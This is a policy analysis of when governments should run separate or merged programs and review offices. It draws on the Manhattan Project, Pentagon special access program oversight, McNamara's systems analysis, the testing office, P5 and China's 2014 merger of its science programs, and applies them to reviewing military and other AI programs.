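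Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends entirely on how strong these effects are, and that nobody had published data on them. In Sagan's illustration, one guard is 75 percent effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. When Bunn instead had each extra guard lower the others' effectiveness by 15 percent of its current level, the force became much more effective and never collapsed. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system and found support for two of Sagan's three effects, but simulating a generic system doesn't measure how strong the effects are in real ones.

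With two AI reviewers who must both approve, carelessness would have to be severe to cancel the benefit. If each went from passing 20 percent of unsafe models to passing 40 percent, the pair would still pass only 16 percent, less than the 20 percent that one careful reviewer would pass. The benefit disappears when each passes about 45 percent, or when the second reviewer just reads the first's report and signs it, because the two then make the same mistakes.

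Agencies may also have their own aims. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, pointed out that earlier work on redundancy had taken agencies' actions as given. In his model, agencies choose how hard to work and may want something different from what their political superiors want. For example, an office that wanted to please developers could not be relied on for an honest second opinion.

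Nuclear plants already hold exercises in which mock attackers try to break in. Bunn recommended that people independent of the guards design exercises to measure the effect of adding more guards. A government could similarly give its AI review offices models with planted dangers and count how many each office finds.

Developers may also look for the easiest reviewer. Suppose a strict office passes 10 percent of unsafe models and a lenient one passes 30 percent. If a developer needs only one approval and can choose where to apply, it will go to the lenient office, and the strict office's work is wasted. If it can try the other office after one rejects the model, an unsafe model has a 37 percent chance of getting through. If it needs both approvals, the chance is 3 percent.

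Aircraft makers cannot easily shop around in this way, because they need each regulator's approval for its own market. Downer recounts that when Boeing sought approval for the 747-400, the American and European regulators disagreed about how to interpret an identically worded rule on separating backup wiring. The stricter European reading forced Boeing to redesign the wiring late in the process and left it with two versions of the aircraft. The second review therefore revealed a real but expensive disagreement, and did not settle which regulator was right.

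### When to keep programs apart

Blanken and Lepore distinguish between parallel programs where the government uses only the best result and those where it uses every result. In the Second World War, for example, Germany used both fighter aircraft and anti-aircraft guns to defend its cities. The same may be true of two AI systems, one for artillery crews and one for pilots. In that case, whether to merge them depends mainly on how much the merger would save and whether one system could serve both groups well.

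If the government will use only one system, separate programs are worth paying for when nobody knows which approach will work, a cheap test can show which is better, and delay is expensive. The programs also need to rely on different assumptions, data and suppliers, and somebody has to be able to stop the weaker one. A government that is unwilling to end programs would do better to start them one at a time, because in Nelson's example two programs that both run to the end cost twice as much as one.

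Duplication is also worth paying for only if the person who chooses between the programs chooses correctly. In 1989, the crew of a British Midland airliner with one failing engine shut down the working one by mistake. A central reviewer who trusts a misleading test could similarly shut down the better of two AI programs.

Review by separate offices makes most sense when missing a danger is much worse than delaying a safe model, and when the developer needs every office's approval. The offices should use different methods and reach their conclusions before they see each other's. If they would only run the same tests on the same data, merging them is probably better, because one office could do that work for less and spend the savings on a new kind of test.

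Separate programs still need someone overseeing all of them. The three teams that relied on planted flaws could each honestly report a 30 percent chance of success whether the government's overall chance was 65.7 percent or 46.8 percent. An official would have to read all three teams' plans to find the assumption they shared.

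## Can a central body see inside secret programs?

A central body can see inside secret programs if somebody with authority over all of them gives it access. Otherwise, secrecy can prevent an official from reading every team's plans. The United States gave a few committees this kind of access in late 1942, when they compared the ways of making material for an atomic bomb. The Defense Department now has a standing committee for its special access programs. Historians can judge the 1942 comparison because its records are open, but outsiders can see little more of the present system than its rules.

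### Comparing routes to the bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, needed either uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that is very hard to separate from the common form, or plutonium, which forms inside a nuclear reactor (then called a pile). By 1942, separate teams were working on a pile and on three ways of separating uranium: forcing it as a gas through fine barriers (gaseous diffusion), spinning it in centrifuges, and bending beams of it with magnets (the electromagnetic method). According to the Department of Energy's online history of the project, a review that May found that no method was clearly ahead and recommended pushing all four toward production as fast as possible.

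In September, senior officials put a Military Policy Committee in charge of the whole effort. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, chaired the committee, and its members included Leslie Groves, the Army general in charge of the project. On November 12, the committee canceled the centrifuge on the advice of Groves and the chemist James Conant (Gosling, *The Manhattan Project*, 1999).

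Groves then appointed a review committee on November 18 as one more check. Warren Lewis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led it, and three members came from the chemical company DuPont. The committee visited the teams in New York, Chicago and Berkeley in the last two weeks of November, according to the Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb*.

The Lewis committee first set a common measure, which Bush's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942) gives as 25 kilograms of uranium-235 or 15 kilograms of plutonium per month. This let the committee compare machines that had almost nothing else in common.

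| Method | Proposed output | Estimated cost | Committee's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | 1 kg of uranium-235 a day | $150 million | Best overall chance of success |
| Pile | 600 g of plutonium a day | $100 million | Possibly the earliest result, but many uncertainties |
| Electromagnetic | About 100 g of uranium-235, for measurements | $10 million | Not a practical military solution at its present capacity |

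Over 30 days, the diffusion plant would make 30 kilograms and the piles 18, each a fifth more than the target. The electromagnetic method would need at least 22,000 cells to make a kilogram a day. The committee proposed building only 110, which at that rate would make 5 grams a day. It said officials should reconsider the method if they could raise each cell's output about fivefold.

Conant disagreed with the Lewis committee about the electromagnetic plant. He thought uranium had more potential as a weapon than plutonium, and he knew that the diffusion plant would yield no enriched uranium until all of it was running. The electromagnetic method was the only one that might produce enough uranium for a bomb in 1944. On December 10, he and the committee compromised on a medium-sized plant, with 500 tanks according to the Military Policy Committee's *Meeting of Executive Committee* (1942). President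 Roosevelt approved the program on December 28.

These reviewers had the access and the common measure that were missing in the 1980s cases, and they reported to people who could act within days, but they still could not choose a single best method. Officials had hoped in June to cut the four methods to one or two within six months. Bush's report kept three because it did not "seem safe" to narrow them further. That caution was probably wise, since by the summer of 1944 both the diffusion plant and the electromagnetic plant were in serious trouble.

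The committee also had a conflict of interest. As its tour was ending, Groves told DuPont to start designing and building piles, so three of the four reviewers were judging a method their employer was about to use. They still ranked gaseous diffusion first, which suggests that they were not simply favoring DuPont's work. But few people were both expert enough to judge the methods and free of any stake in them, and secrecy left even fewer to choose from.

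### The method left out

The Lewis committee's ranking did not include thermal diffusion, the method the physicist Philip Abelson was using to enrich uranium at the Naval Research Laboratory. In a tall column with a hot wall and a cold wall, the lighter form of uranium tends to collect on the hot side. According to the Department of Energy's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion*, Roosevelt had ordered that the bomb be an Army program and that the Navy stay out of its deliberations. The Navy mainly wanted nuclear power for submarines, and its researchers competed with the Army's project while isolated from it, as the Naval Submarine League describes. When the Navy's Ross Gunn asked Bush for details of reactor design in January 1943, Bush refused. Gunn did not know that the Chicago team had already built a working reactor.

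The project's leaders knew about Abelson's work. Bush and Conant received reports on it in the summer of 1942 and decided that it would take too long to make a major contribution. Groves visited the pilot plant that September, and again in December with Lewis. Early in 1943, reviewers calculated that a plant able to do all the enrichment would need about 21,800 columns and would run for 600 days before reaching a steady state. They recommended that the Navy expand the work but did not think Abelson's method could replace gaseous diffusion.

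This conclusion was reasonable in that thermal diffusion could not produce bomb material alone, but the review should have considered using it to produce slightly enriched uranium for another plant to finish. One of the reviewers, Eger Murphree, suggested a similar idea in 1943, but the project's scientific committee turned him down. In April 1944, Robert Oppenheimer, who led the bomb laboratory, proposed to Groves that Abelson's product could feed the electromagnetic plant until engineers solved the problems with gaseous diffusion. Groves had lost track of the Navy's progress by then, but he immediately saw the idea's value. That September he gave a contractor 90 days to bring 2,142 columns into operation, compared with 100 in Abelson's own plant.

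The new plant probably made the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb available only about a week sooner. An earlier start might have saved more time, but nobody can say how much. The case shows a weakness in ranking secret programs as rivals, because a program that loses every comparison may still be useful to one of the winners. A single review may also not be enough. Abelson's method became more valuable after 1943 because other methods ran into trouble, and a reviewer would have noticed this only by continuing to watch all of them.

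### Who can see special access programs now

Until shortly before the 1994 commission reported, a military department could take a proposed special access program straight to the deputy secretary of defense. *Classification Management* notes that no central procedure existed for assessing such proposals. The Department of Defense then created the Special Access Program Oversight Committee. The current rules for the committee are in the department's *Special Access Program Policy* (Directive 5205.07, 2024), which took effect on September 12, 2024, and had not been amended by July 2025. The procedures are in a companion document, the department's *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (Instruction 5205.11, 2024).

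The department arranges its secret programs in a tree. Broad "umbrellas" contain compartments, which can contain smaller compartments. Officials are supposed to group similar secrets together, which makes duplicates easier to find. Comparing every pair among 100 programs would take 4,950 checks, but if officials sort the programs into ten umbrellas of ten, comparing only the pairs within each umbrella takes 450. They could then miss a match between programs in different umbrellas. AI programs may be especially hard to sort because the same object-recognition method could appear in one program about aircraft and another about undersea sensors.

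The head of the military department or agency that owns a secret manages its protection, while a separate official, the oversight authority, supervises the program. The five oversight authorities are the under secretaries for research, acquisition, policy and intelligence, and the director of the Special Access Program Central Office. The Department of Defense instruction requires them to ensure that programs "do not duplicate or overlap." This is stricter than GAO's standard, which accepts that overlap can be useful, and the instruction makes no exception for programs the department deliberately runs in parallel. Each authority is responsible only for its assigned programs, so if the under secretary for research supervises one program and the under secretary for intelligence supervises a duplicate, they have to consult each other to discover the overlap.

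Someone in the central office is most likely to notice. Its director reports directly to the deputy secretary and runs the system from day to day. The director also chairs the Senior Working Group, where the heads of the corresponding offices in the military services, the Joint Staff and the under secretaries' staffs vote on proposals. When they disagree, the matter goes to the Senior Review Group, which has no chair, and then if necessary to the Oversight Committee. The deputy secretary chairs that committee, whose members include the under secretaries, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second-ranking leaders of the services. Recommendations to the deputy secretary must include any dissenting members' views.

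The Oversight Committee reviews the programs every year, mainly to decide whether they still need special protection. It also considers whether field commanders could start using what the programs have built, and whether to share it with other agencies or allies. The instruction does not require it to rank programs by performance or cost. The acquisition chief, the research chief and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs each run separate reviews of groups of secret programs.

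Two other officials can check what program managers report. The director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation gives the secretary independent advice on what secret capabilities cost. The director sits on the Oversight Committee, though the office's representative has no vote in the working group. The director could therefore present an estimate like Gaylord Christle's for the A-12 to the deputy secretary in person, but the deputy secretary could ignore it.

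The director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees trials of weapons under realistic conditions, has a smaller role, which the Department of Defense directive describes in one sentence. The director identifies secret acquisition programs for test oversight, in coordination with the acquisition and research offices, but is not a member of the Oversight Committee. An AI program that never became a formal acquisition might therefore receive no independent test of this kind, and the committee would then have to rely on the developer's results.

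### Checking a new program against the old ones

Suppose the Air Force has built an AI system that tells real missile launchers from decoys and wants to make it a special access program. The Army already has a similar system in its own secret program.

The Air Force sends a request to the central office, which gives the project a number and places it under a temporary umbrella. The Air Force then has 45 days to submit a plan that describes the secret in plain language, explains why ordinary classification would not protect it, proposes a place for it among the existing programs, and states when the special protection should end. If the Air Force wants a new compartment, it also has to justify one.

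The director of the central office then calls the working group together. If the Army's representative recognizes the description, the group can agree to put the Air Force system into the Army's existing program, and the director can approve this. If the group thinks the secret is unlike anything in the tree, the deputy secretary decides. The group can also conclude that the system doesn't need special protection. If nobody decides within 210 days, the project ends automatically unless it has a waiver. Before creating a new umbrella, the department has to notify the defense committees in Congress and wait 30 days.

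After a reviewer found the match, the officials who review budgets and portfolios would still have to decide whether the government should pay for both systems or choose one. Several parts of the department may use one special access program to protect similar secrets, so the Army and the Air Force could each keep building their own system under the same code name. A reviewer would find it easier to compare the two, but the plan does not have to include the system's cost or test results.

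The check also depends on how the Air Force describes its system. An office that wants its own program has little reason to stress its system's similarity to another. It might write "decoy rejection" where the Army wrote "launcher recognition", and representatives who are security managers may not realize the two are nearly the same. Unless someone with technical knowledge read both files, the working group might trust a manager's description as readily as Pentagon leaders trusted the A-12 contractors.

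Public evidence shows that this structure exists but not how well it finds duplication. Neither document requires the department to publish how many proposals the working group has matched with existing programs, or how many program mergers resulted. GAO's comparison of secret and ordinary programs dates from 1992, before the Oversight Committee existed. The department could test the working group by submitting an invented proposal that closely resembles a real program but uses different words, then checking whether anyone notices the similarity.

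### What happened to the 1994 recommendations

The 1994 commission, which had criticized the way managers set their own rules for secret programs, wanted to replace the classification system with a simpler one, but President Clinton's 1995 executive order kept the three existing levels. In 1999, its successor, the Joint Security Commission II, listed the status of each recommendation and marked most of those on special access as implemented.

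This record is less impressive than it looks. The list cites a memorandum from the deputy secretary and a later intelligence directive as the source of nearly all these items. But the memorandum is dated January 5, 1994, and the commission did not report until the following month. The Pentagon may therefore have been taking credit for changes it had already decided to make. The commission had supported some of them, including the new Oversight Committee.

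The 1999 list also shortens one of the commission's recommendations. The commission had asked officials to review similar secret programs to "ensure reciprocity and eliminate redundancy." Reciprocity means that agencies accept one another's security clearances and approved buildings. The list describes the recommendation only as a review to ensure reciprocity, possibly to save space. It marks the recommendation "implemented," but that is not evidence that anyone looked for redundant programs and closed them.

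Common security rules took longer. The Joint Security Commission II found little progress for several years after 1994, followed by 18 months of energetic work. By 1999, a single set of rules had replaced the services' separate manuals. But there was still no database of who had access to which programs, and the commission thought the lack of one had "stymied" the reforms.

The 2024 directive requires the central office to keep a single repository of that kind, which also covers the buildings approved for secret work. The repository would help a reviewer find an engineer who already had access to both the Army's and the Air Force's systems. The directive does not require the repository to describe what the programs do, so it would not show that the two systems were alike.

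The 1994 commission also wanted an office outside the world of secret programs to oversee their security. Many people had told it that managers used special access to speed up purchasing and limit oversight. The Pentagon gave the job to an assistant secretary of defense, according to the Joint Security Commission II. The under secretary for intelligence and security now has the job and is also one of the five oversight authorities for the programs, so the overseer is not really outside the system.

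### Reviewers outside the Pentagon

The government has a classification overseer, the Information Security Oversight Office, but its right to review these programs has been disputed. In November 2017, the Air Force issued a new special access policy that did not acknowledge the office's authority over its programs. The Federation of American Scientists' *US Air Force Updates Policy on Special Access Programs* (2017) reported that the office's director, Mark Bradley, called this an error. He had a strong case, because the president's executive order on classification expressly gives the director access to such programs, and an Air Force policy cannot override it. Bradley planned to raise this with the Air Force. The Pentagon's 2024 directive names an official to deal with his office on policy but does not mention its access to programs. Even with access, the office's main concern is whether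 agencies classify information properly, so it could read two program files and find both correctly classified without asking whether the government needed both programs.

Congress could ask that question, since it pays for the programs. The 1994 commission saw no need to change how the Pentagon reported to Congress. Secrecy & Government Bulletin's *Protecting Government Against the Public* (1994) criticized the commission, arguing that reforms inside the executive branch would achieve little without an outside check. It cited Patricia Schroeder, who led the House subcommittee on military research and technology and complained that she was not cleared for all the programs.

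Members of the defense committees can now see most special access programs, with waived programs the main exception. The defense secretary can waive the usual reports to Congress for a program whose existence the government does not admit, if the secretary decides that those reports would harm national security. The chair of each relevant committee, its senior member from the other party, its staff directors and one security manager may then see the program, and others need approval from the secretary or the deputy. These few people have many other duties, and they cannot ask the rest of the committee's staff for help with a technical comparison. The Pentagon's own Oversight Committee can still see waived programs and must consider each year whether they should stay waived.

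Few congressional staff are cleared even for ordinary special access programs. On each committee, one staff member from each party may have access to all such programs. GAO's auditors can get access for specific projects, usually after the Pentagon consults the committees' leaders. This arrangement suits an audit of a known problem better than a search for duplicate programs, because the auditors would have to know which programs to ask for before they had seen them.

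### The price of seeing everything

Inside the Pentagon, too, the rules limit access to each program to as few people as necessary. An expert who wants to examine a program needs a nomination from someone who already has access to it. The program's own staff can therefore influence who reviews it, although the director of the central office can approve access to any program. Contractors see only the programs they have contracts for. This restriction could be a serious limitation for AI, because the engineers best able to recognize that two systems share a flawed model may work for the companies that build those systems.

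A small group of officials has access to every special access program. Access is based on a person's organization and position, and the deputy secretary approves the arrangement each year. The Department of Defense instruction does not give the size of the group or require that anyone in it understand AI.

These officials are also the people a foreign spy would most want to recruit, because one of them could betray every program rather than a single compartment. Even the repository would be valuable to a spy, because it shows whom to approach and where the secret work takes place. Background checks reduce the risk of betrayal but can fall behind. In 1999, the Joint Security Commission II reported estimates that as many as 700,000 people in the Defense Department were overdue for a new check.

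A central body could reduce the risk by keeping a one-page description of each program and opening the full files only when two descriptions looked alike. If it did this for ten pairs out of 100 programs, it would see at most 20 programs in full. It would probably catch two systems that did the same job, provided their managers had described them honestly. It would be less likely to catch three different systems that relied on the same bad test data, because a manager who did not know the data were bad would have no reason to mention the data in a one-page description.

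## Which structures let one body compare many programs?

The simplest way for one body to compare programs is to keep a short description of each. Governments have also set up central analysis offices, boards that can move money, independent test offices and panels of outside experts, and some have merged the programs outright. All six structures bring information together in one place, but they differ in how well the recipients understand the programs and what they can do about them.

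### A table that every agency fills in

The US Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program (NITRD) grew out of a 1991 law on high-performance computing. Officials from the agencies that fund computing research and from the White House's science and budget offices take part in its subcommittee. Every year the agencies classify their spending under shared categories, currently 12, using NITRD's published definitions. NITRD then publishes the figures in one table, with a row for each agency.

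Agencies requested just over $2.8 billion for AI research in fiscal 2026, according to the latest NITRD report (2026). About $1.8 billion of this is in the AI category. The rest is for AI work within projects that agencies filed under other categories, such as robotics or data analysis. In the AI category alone, the National Science Foundation requested the most, at $412 million, while the National Institutes of Health (NIH) requested $172 million. When AI work in other categories is included, NIH ranks first with $748 million, compared with the foundation's $517 million.

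The subcommittee can see this spending, but its tables list neither projects nor results. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) asked for $242 million in the AI category, and the rest of the Defense Department asked for $340 million. The table would not show if both sums included a system for recognizing the same vehicles. The National Security Agency and the intelligence agencies' research arm both belong to the program, but neither has its own row.

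The table also comes late. The president sent the 2026 budget to Congress in May 2025, and NITRD published its report a year later, when less than half of the fiscal year remained. The subcommittee cannot order an agency to drop a project. The report describes the government's AI investments as designed to reduce duplication, but to check this, an official would have to ask the agencies what they were building.

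### McNamara's analysts

When Robert McNamara became defense secretary in 1961, each military service largely planned its own forces and budget. His comptroller, the economist Charles Hitch, introduced the planning-programming-budgeting system, which grouped forces by purpose and projected their costs several years ahead. The Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles went into the same group as the Navy's missile submarines, because all were meant to deter or fight a nuclear war.

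A small staff of analysts, several of them from RAND, compared the programs in each group. Alain Enthoven, their head, took over systems analysis in the comptroller's office in 1961 and became an assistant secretary in 1965, according to the interviewer's introduction to Enthoven's *Oral History Transcript* (1968). The analysts often asked how much the next purchase would add. In one of their best-known calculations, 400 one-megaton warheads would destroy 76 percent of Soviet industry and 800 would destroy 77 percent, so the second 400 would add almost nothing by that measure, whichever service owned them.

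The analysts could not cancel a weapon, so their influence depended on McNamara. In December 1962 he canceled Skybolt, a missile that Air Force bombers were to carry, after its costs had grown and its early tests had failed. He argued that other missiles, including the Navy's submarine-launched ones, could do the job. If the Air Force had compared Skybolt only with its own projects, it might never have considered the Navy's missiles. But comparing American weapons could not show the diplomatic effects of canceling Skybolt. Britain had planned its nuclear force around the missile, and the cancellation caused a diplomatic crisis.

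Central control also let one person's mistake affect several services. McNamara wanted the Air Force and the Navy to save money by sharing a new fighter, the F-111. Their programs looked similar, but the services needed different aircraft. The Navy's version grew too heavy for carriers, and its development ended in 1968.

President Johnson ordered civilian agencies to adopt the system in 1965. Four years later, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that the order had damaged the analysis it was supposed to encourage. The Defense Department had started with analysts who had studied its problems for years and a secretary who understood their work and wanted to use it. Most other agencies had neither, but they still had to analyze everything in time for the annual budget. They produced a great deal of paper that few officials used. Wildavsky thought nobody knew how to do program budgeting,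 and he wanted to separate analysis from the budget cycle so that skilled people could study a few important questions properly.

Acquisition Talk's *Has program budgeting failed the world over?* (2020) makes a broader version of this argument. It says program budgeting can work as intended only if officials know how every important program affects every other, which is more than any person or group can know. It recommends designing organizations so that mistakes are easy to notice and reverse. Nelson's prototypes fit that advice well, because the Air Force could drop them after a test flight.

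Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith defended the system in their 1971 book *How Much Is Enough?*, and Time's *Too Little McNamara?* judged that they made a strong case. Enthoven and Smith complained that some members of Congress did not seem to want the better information they were getting. Acquisition Talk's *Who should make multi-billion dollar decisions?* (2019) answers that program figures are of little use to people who don't know their context. More recently, Meyers and Wong's *In Defense of Defense Analysis* pointed out that the services still duplicate one another's capabilities needlessly, and wondered how much worse off the Pentagon would be without McNamara's system and its successors.

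This last reply is a reasonable guess, since nobody can observe that other Pentagon. Meyers and Wong's claim that McNamara used the system to move power from the services to his own office is better supported. Schlesinger (1967), in *Systems Analysis and the Political Process*, had already complained that people spent too much effort debating whether such methods were desirable in the abstract, and asked how they worked in a highly politicized setting. Wildavsky's criticism is also largely compatible with the defenders' reply, because he accepted that the Defense Department had favorable conditions for a limited version of the system and objected mostly to extending it elsewhere. A government that wanted a similar office for AI would first need to find capable analysts and a minister willing to read their work.

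### The comptroller without McNamara

The comptroller's office, where the system began, still sets financial policy for the whole department. But GAO's *DOD Fiscal Management*, published on November 30, 2026, found no document that gives the comptroller authority to enforce that policy. IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Urged To Grant Fraud Crackdown Powers* explains that the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force report directly to the defense secretary. If the Army ignored a policy, the comptroller could take the matter to the defense secretary but could not cite a document requiring the Army to comply.

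The department's other arrangements were also weak. Its main oversight body for long-term financial management had been inactive since September 2025. A second official was supposed to help the comptroller's office lead anti-fraud work, but officials told GAO this had never happened. In November 2026 the department failed its annual audit for the ninth year in a row, because auditors could not get enough evidence to judge whether its financial statements were reliable.

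Weak authority is probably only part of the explanation. In the same audit cycle, 14 of the department's 25 reporting entities received clean opinions, three more than the year before, so some improved without anyone gaining the power to compel them. GAO also did not find that fraud had occurred. It recommended that the secretary give the oversight bodies "unambiguous authority," and the department partly agreed, but IBTimes UK reports that GAO thought the department's planned measures did not address the problem.

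An AI office could easily end up in the comptroller's position. If it wrote a common test but had no written power to make the services take it, a service that expected to do badly could decline.

### Boards that can move money

Senior officials sit on a portfolio review board and can act on what they learn, as the Military Policy Committee did when it dropped the centrifuge in 1942.

A recent example is Replicator, which Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced in August 2023 with the aim of fielding thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within two years. Hicks and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff led a steering group that picked and sped up systems, many of which the services were already developing. The group found about $500 million for fiscal 2024, but it needed Congress to approve moving some of that from other accounts. The group could choose and fund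 systems but depended on manufacturers to build them, and by the deadline the Pentagon had reportedly fielded hundreds, not thousands.

A board needs more than a ranking to decide which program to fund. In the earlier example of software for finding flaws in a power grid, the energy ministry's system found 70 of 100 flaws and the defense ministry's found 55. Suppose the board has another $10 million. The energy team expects the money to raise its score to 72, and the defense team expects to reach 68. If each ministry will use its own system, the board should fund the defense team, which expects to gain 13 points instead of 2. If the government will use only the better system, the board should fund the energy team, because the defense system would still score below the energy system's current 70. The board also has to decide how far to trust these forecasts, since both teams want the money.

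Members of such a board often run some of the programs under review. An Army representative may support a weak Navy program in return for the Navy's vote on a weak Army one. An outside chair with control of the budget can resist such bargains, which is a good reason to have the deputy secretary lead the board.

Many bodies that look like portfolio boards cannot move money. In February 2026, GAO found that the Pentagon's research and engineering office lacked the authority to certify the services' budgets, so it could not formally judge whether those budgets matched the department's technology priorities. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that GAO put its proposal to lawmakers because only they could give the office that authority. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was putting the same office in charge of its innovation organizations.

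Ammunition is a clearer case. The Pentagon set up working groups to increase production, but GAO found that they had neither decision-making power nor leaders with the authority to act, according to Інше ТВ's *Пентагон за Ґегсета не здатний до комплексного планування* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the audit. The Army expanded production of 155-millimeter shells to relieve a shortage, but nobody had designed the expansion to meet the whole department's needs. GAO warned that the Pentagon might also buy more of some munitions than it needs. Congress had provided at least $25 billion for munitions in 2025, which a board with decision-making power could have directed.

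Such a board would also have needed better records. The department had not regularly checked its shared ammunition database against the services' own figures. Інше ТВ reports that the Pentagon agreed to write an overall plan, name an office to carry it out and set regular dates for these checks.

In November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a different arrangement for weapons in general, in which "portfolio acquisition executives" would replace the officials who had managed groups of programs. An executive who can make trade-offs between programs should be able to act faster than a committee. But each executive works within a single service, so an Army executive has no obvious way to compare an Army program with a similar one in the Navy.

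### An independent test office

Congress created the Pentagon's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after complaints that weapons were reaching troops without realistic testing. The military services still run the tests, but the director's staff approve the test plans for weapons on an oversight list, examine the results and report to the defense secretary and Congress. By law, a major weapon cannot go into full production until the director has reported on it, but the secretary may approve production even if the report is unfavorable.

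In an early case, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger canceled the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun in 1985, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion on it. Realistic tests had shown that it did not improve on existing weapons enough to justify its cost. That decision rested on a comparison between a new program and what the Army already had, but the office more often judges whether one weapon works in combat conditions. It can therefore pass two similar weapons without saying which the government should keep.

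The office is also easy to weaken because the secretary it reports to controls its staff. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He wrote in a memo that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025).

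The office lost between 63 and 76 percent of its civilian workforce, depending on the starting point. Before the order, 82 civilians worked there. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorized civilian posts in May 2025, while other accounts of the same audit give 126. The office had recovered to 45 posts by January 2026, but unevenly. The cyber team went from 10 posts to 5 and back to 9, while the land warfare team went from 19 to 4 and then only to 5.

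The oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. By GAO's count of posts, there were about three programs for each civilian before the cuts, almost six just after them and just under four by January 2026. These averages make the office look better staffed than it was, because they count administrative staff and because the list had shrunk. Some programs left the list for ordinary reasons, such as finishing their tests or being cancelled. The office removed others because it decided it no longer needed to oversee them.

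Staff told GAO that they had more programs to follow, some in fields they did not know. A halt to a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months, and they lost secure rooms they needed for classified programs. The office also lost senior civilian posts. A letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) quotes GAO's finding that the civilians who held them had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programs.

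The largest gap may be in programs that the office doesn't oversee at all. The Pentagon has a fast-track route for new weapons, and in February 2026 the oversight list included only 15 of the roughly 110 efforts on that route, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to cover more of these efforts. Staff worried that the services could choose the fast track to avoid tests that the law otherwise requires. Military AI systems that change quickly seem well suited to that route.

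GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some of the office's processes. It did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a defect the smaller staff had missed, so there is evidence of higher risk but not of harm. Outsiders will also find harm harder to detect because the office took its annual reports off its public website in August 2026. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), a defense official said that adversaries could use AI to turn the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. That danger is plausible, but the reports had given voters and independent experts a rare way to compare how well programs were doing.

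### A panel that ranks projects

American particle physicists rank their own projects through the Particle Physics Project Prioritization Panel (P5). The latest panel had about 30 members, all physicists from universities and laboratories. The panel starts from proposals the field has debated publicly, and it receives cost estimates along with budgets from the two agencies that fund the projects, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation. In 2023 the agencies gave the panel two budgets to plan for, and in the tighter one spending would grow by only 2 percent a year.

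The fixed budgets make the panel's work useful because they force it to compare projects instead of calling them all important. P5 has to say what it would postpone or leave out if money runs short, and the agencies can then cite the physicists' own list when they refuse a project.

The agencies can also refuse the projects P5 ranks highest. In December 2023, P5 ranked CMB-S4, a set of telescopes for studying faint radiation from the early universe, first among its proposed new large projects. In May 2024 the National Science Foundation declined to move the project into its design stage, partly because the foundation's South Pole station needed repairs, and a year later both agencies ended their support. Something similar happened in 2010, when P5 advised running the Tevatron, an accelerator near Chicago, for three more years if the government could find extra money. The Energy Department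 could not find it, and the machine closed in 2011.

It is hard to establish that the panel has won money from Congress by presenting a united field, though physicists often credit it with doing so. The Energy Department's budget for particle physics rose 46 percent, from about $800 million in 2014, when an earlier P5 report came out, to nearly $1.2 billion in 2023. Over the same period, the budget of the department's whole science office rose about 60 percent.

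Copying P5 for AI would be difficult. The panel works because physicists propose most of their projects in the open and many experts understand several of those projects. Companies and defense ministries would not publish their AI plans as openly. The panel's members also have a stake in the results, as the DuPont engineers did on the Lewis committee. The panel lasts only as long as the agencies want its advice. In 2025 the Energy Department dissolved the advisory committee P5 reported to and gave its work to a single committee covering all the sciences the department funds.

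### Merging the programs

By 2014, China's central government had about a hundred science and technology programs under some 40 departments. Officials complained that the programs were scattered, repetitive and closed to one another, and that researchers could seek money for the same project from several of them. That December, the State Council, China's cabinet, chose the most drastic remedy and announced that it would merge the programs into five groups: basic research grants, major national projects, key research and development, funds to encourage business innovation, and laboratories and talent.

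The reform also created most of the other structures. A conference of ministries, led by the Ministry of Science and Technology, would set priorities and divide the work. A committee of experts would advise it, and professional agencies would handle applications and manage projects. A single information system would hold the records, so a reviewer could check whether a team already had money for the same work. The new key research program started in 2016 and absorbed two older programs, 863 and 973.

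This gave the center more control than NITRD's subcommittee or P5 has ever had, because the center could see applications, compare them under common rules and decide which to fund. But a merger can reduce the number of programs more than the number of separate efforts. The key research program soon contained dozens of special projects, each with its own topic and managers. These projects could still overlap, although a shared database should make overlaps easier to find. The reform dealt with civilian science, so it gave reviewers little help in comparing a civilian AI project with a military one.

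When funding programs merge, researchers lose the chance to try a second funder. Suppose two programs each fund half of all good proposals, and their mistakes are independent. A good proposal that can go to both has a 75 percent chance of getting money. If the government merges the programs and still funds half of the good proposals, the chance falls to 50 percent. The merged program would have to judge proposals better, or fund more of them, to make up the difference. A second funder is most valuable for unusual ideas, which one set of reviewers may dislike for the same reason every time.

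China reorganized again in 2023. The Communist Party set up a central commission to direct science policy, and the science ministry stopped managing individual projects and handed some of its duties to other ministries. It is hard to tell from this whether the first merger failed or achieved only some of its aims. The government also changed its research budget, priorities and institutions over the same years, so comparing results before and after the merger would not isolate its effect.

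### Who can see, compare and decide

The table describes how each structure worked in the cases above. A government can combine structures, as China did. A defense secretary also combines them when using a test office's results in a budget review.

| Structure | See | Compare | Decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget table (NITRD) | Spending by agency and category, with some secret work missing | Amounts of money, but not results | No |
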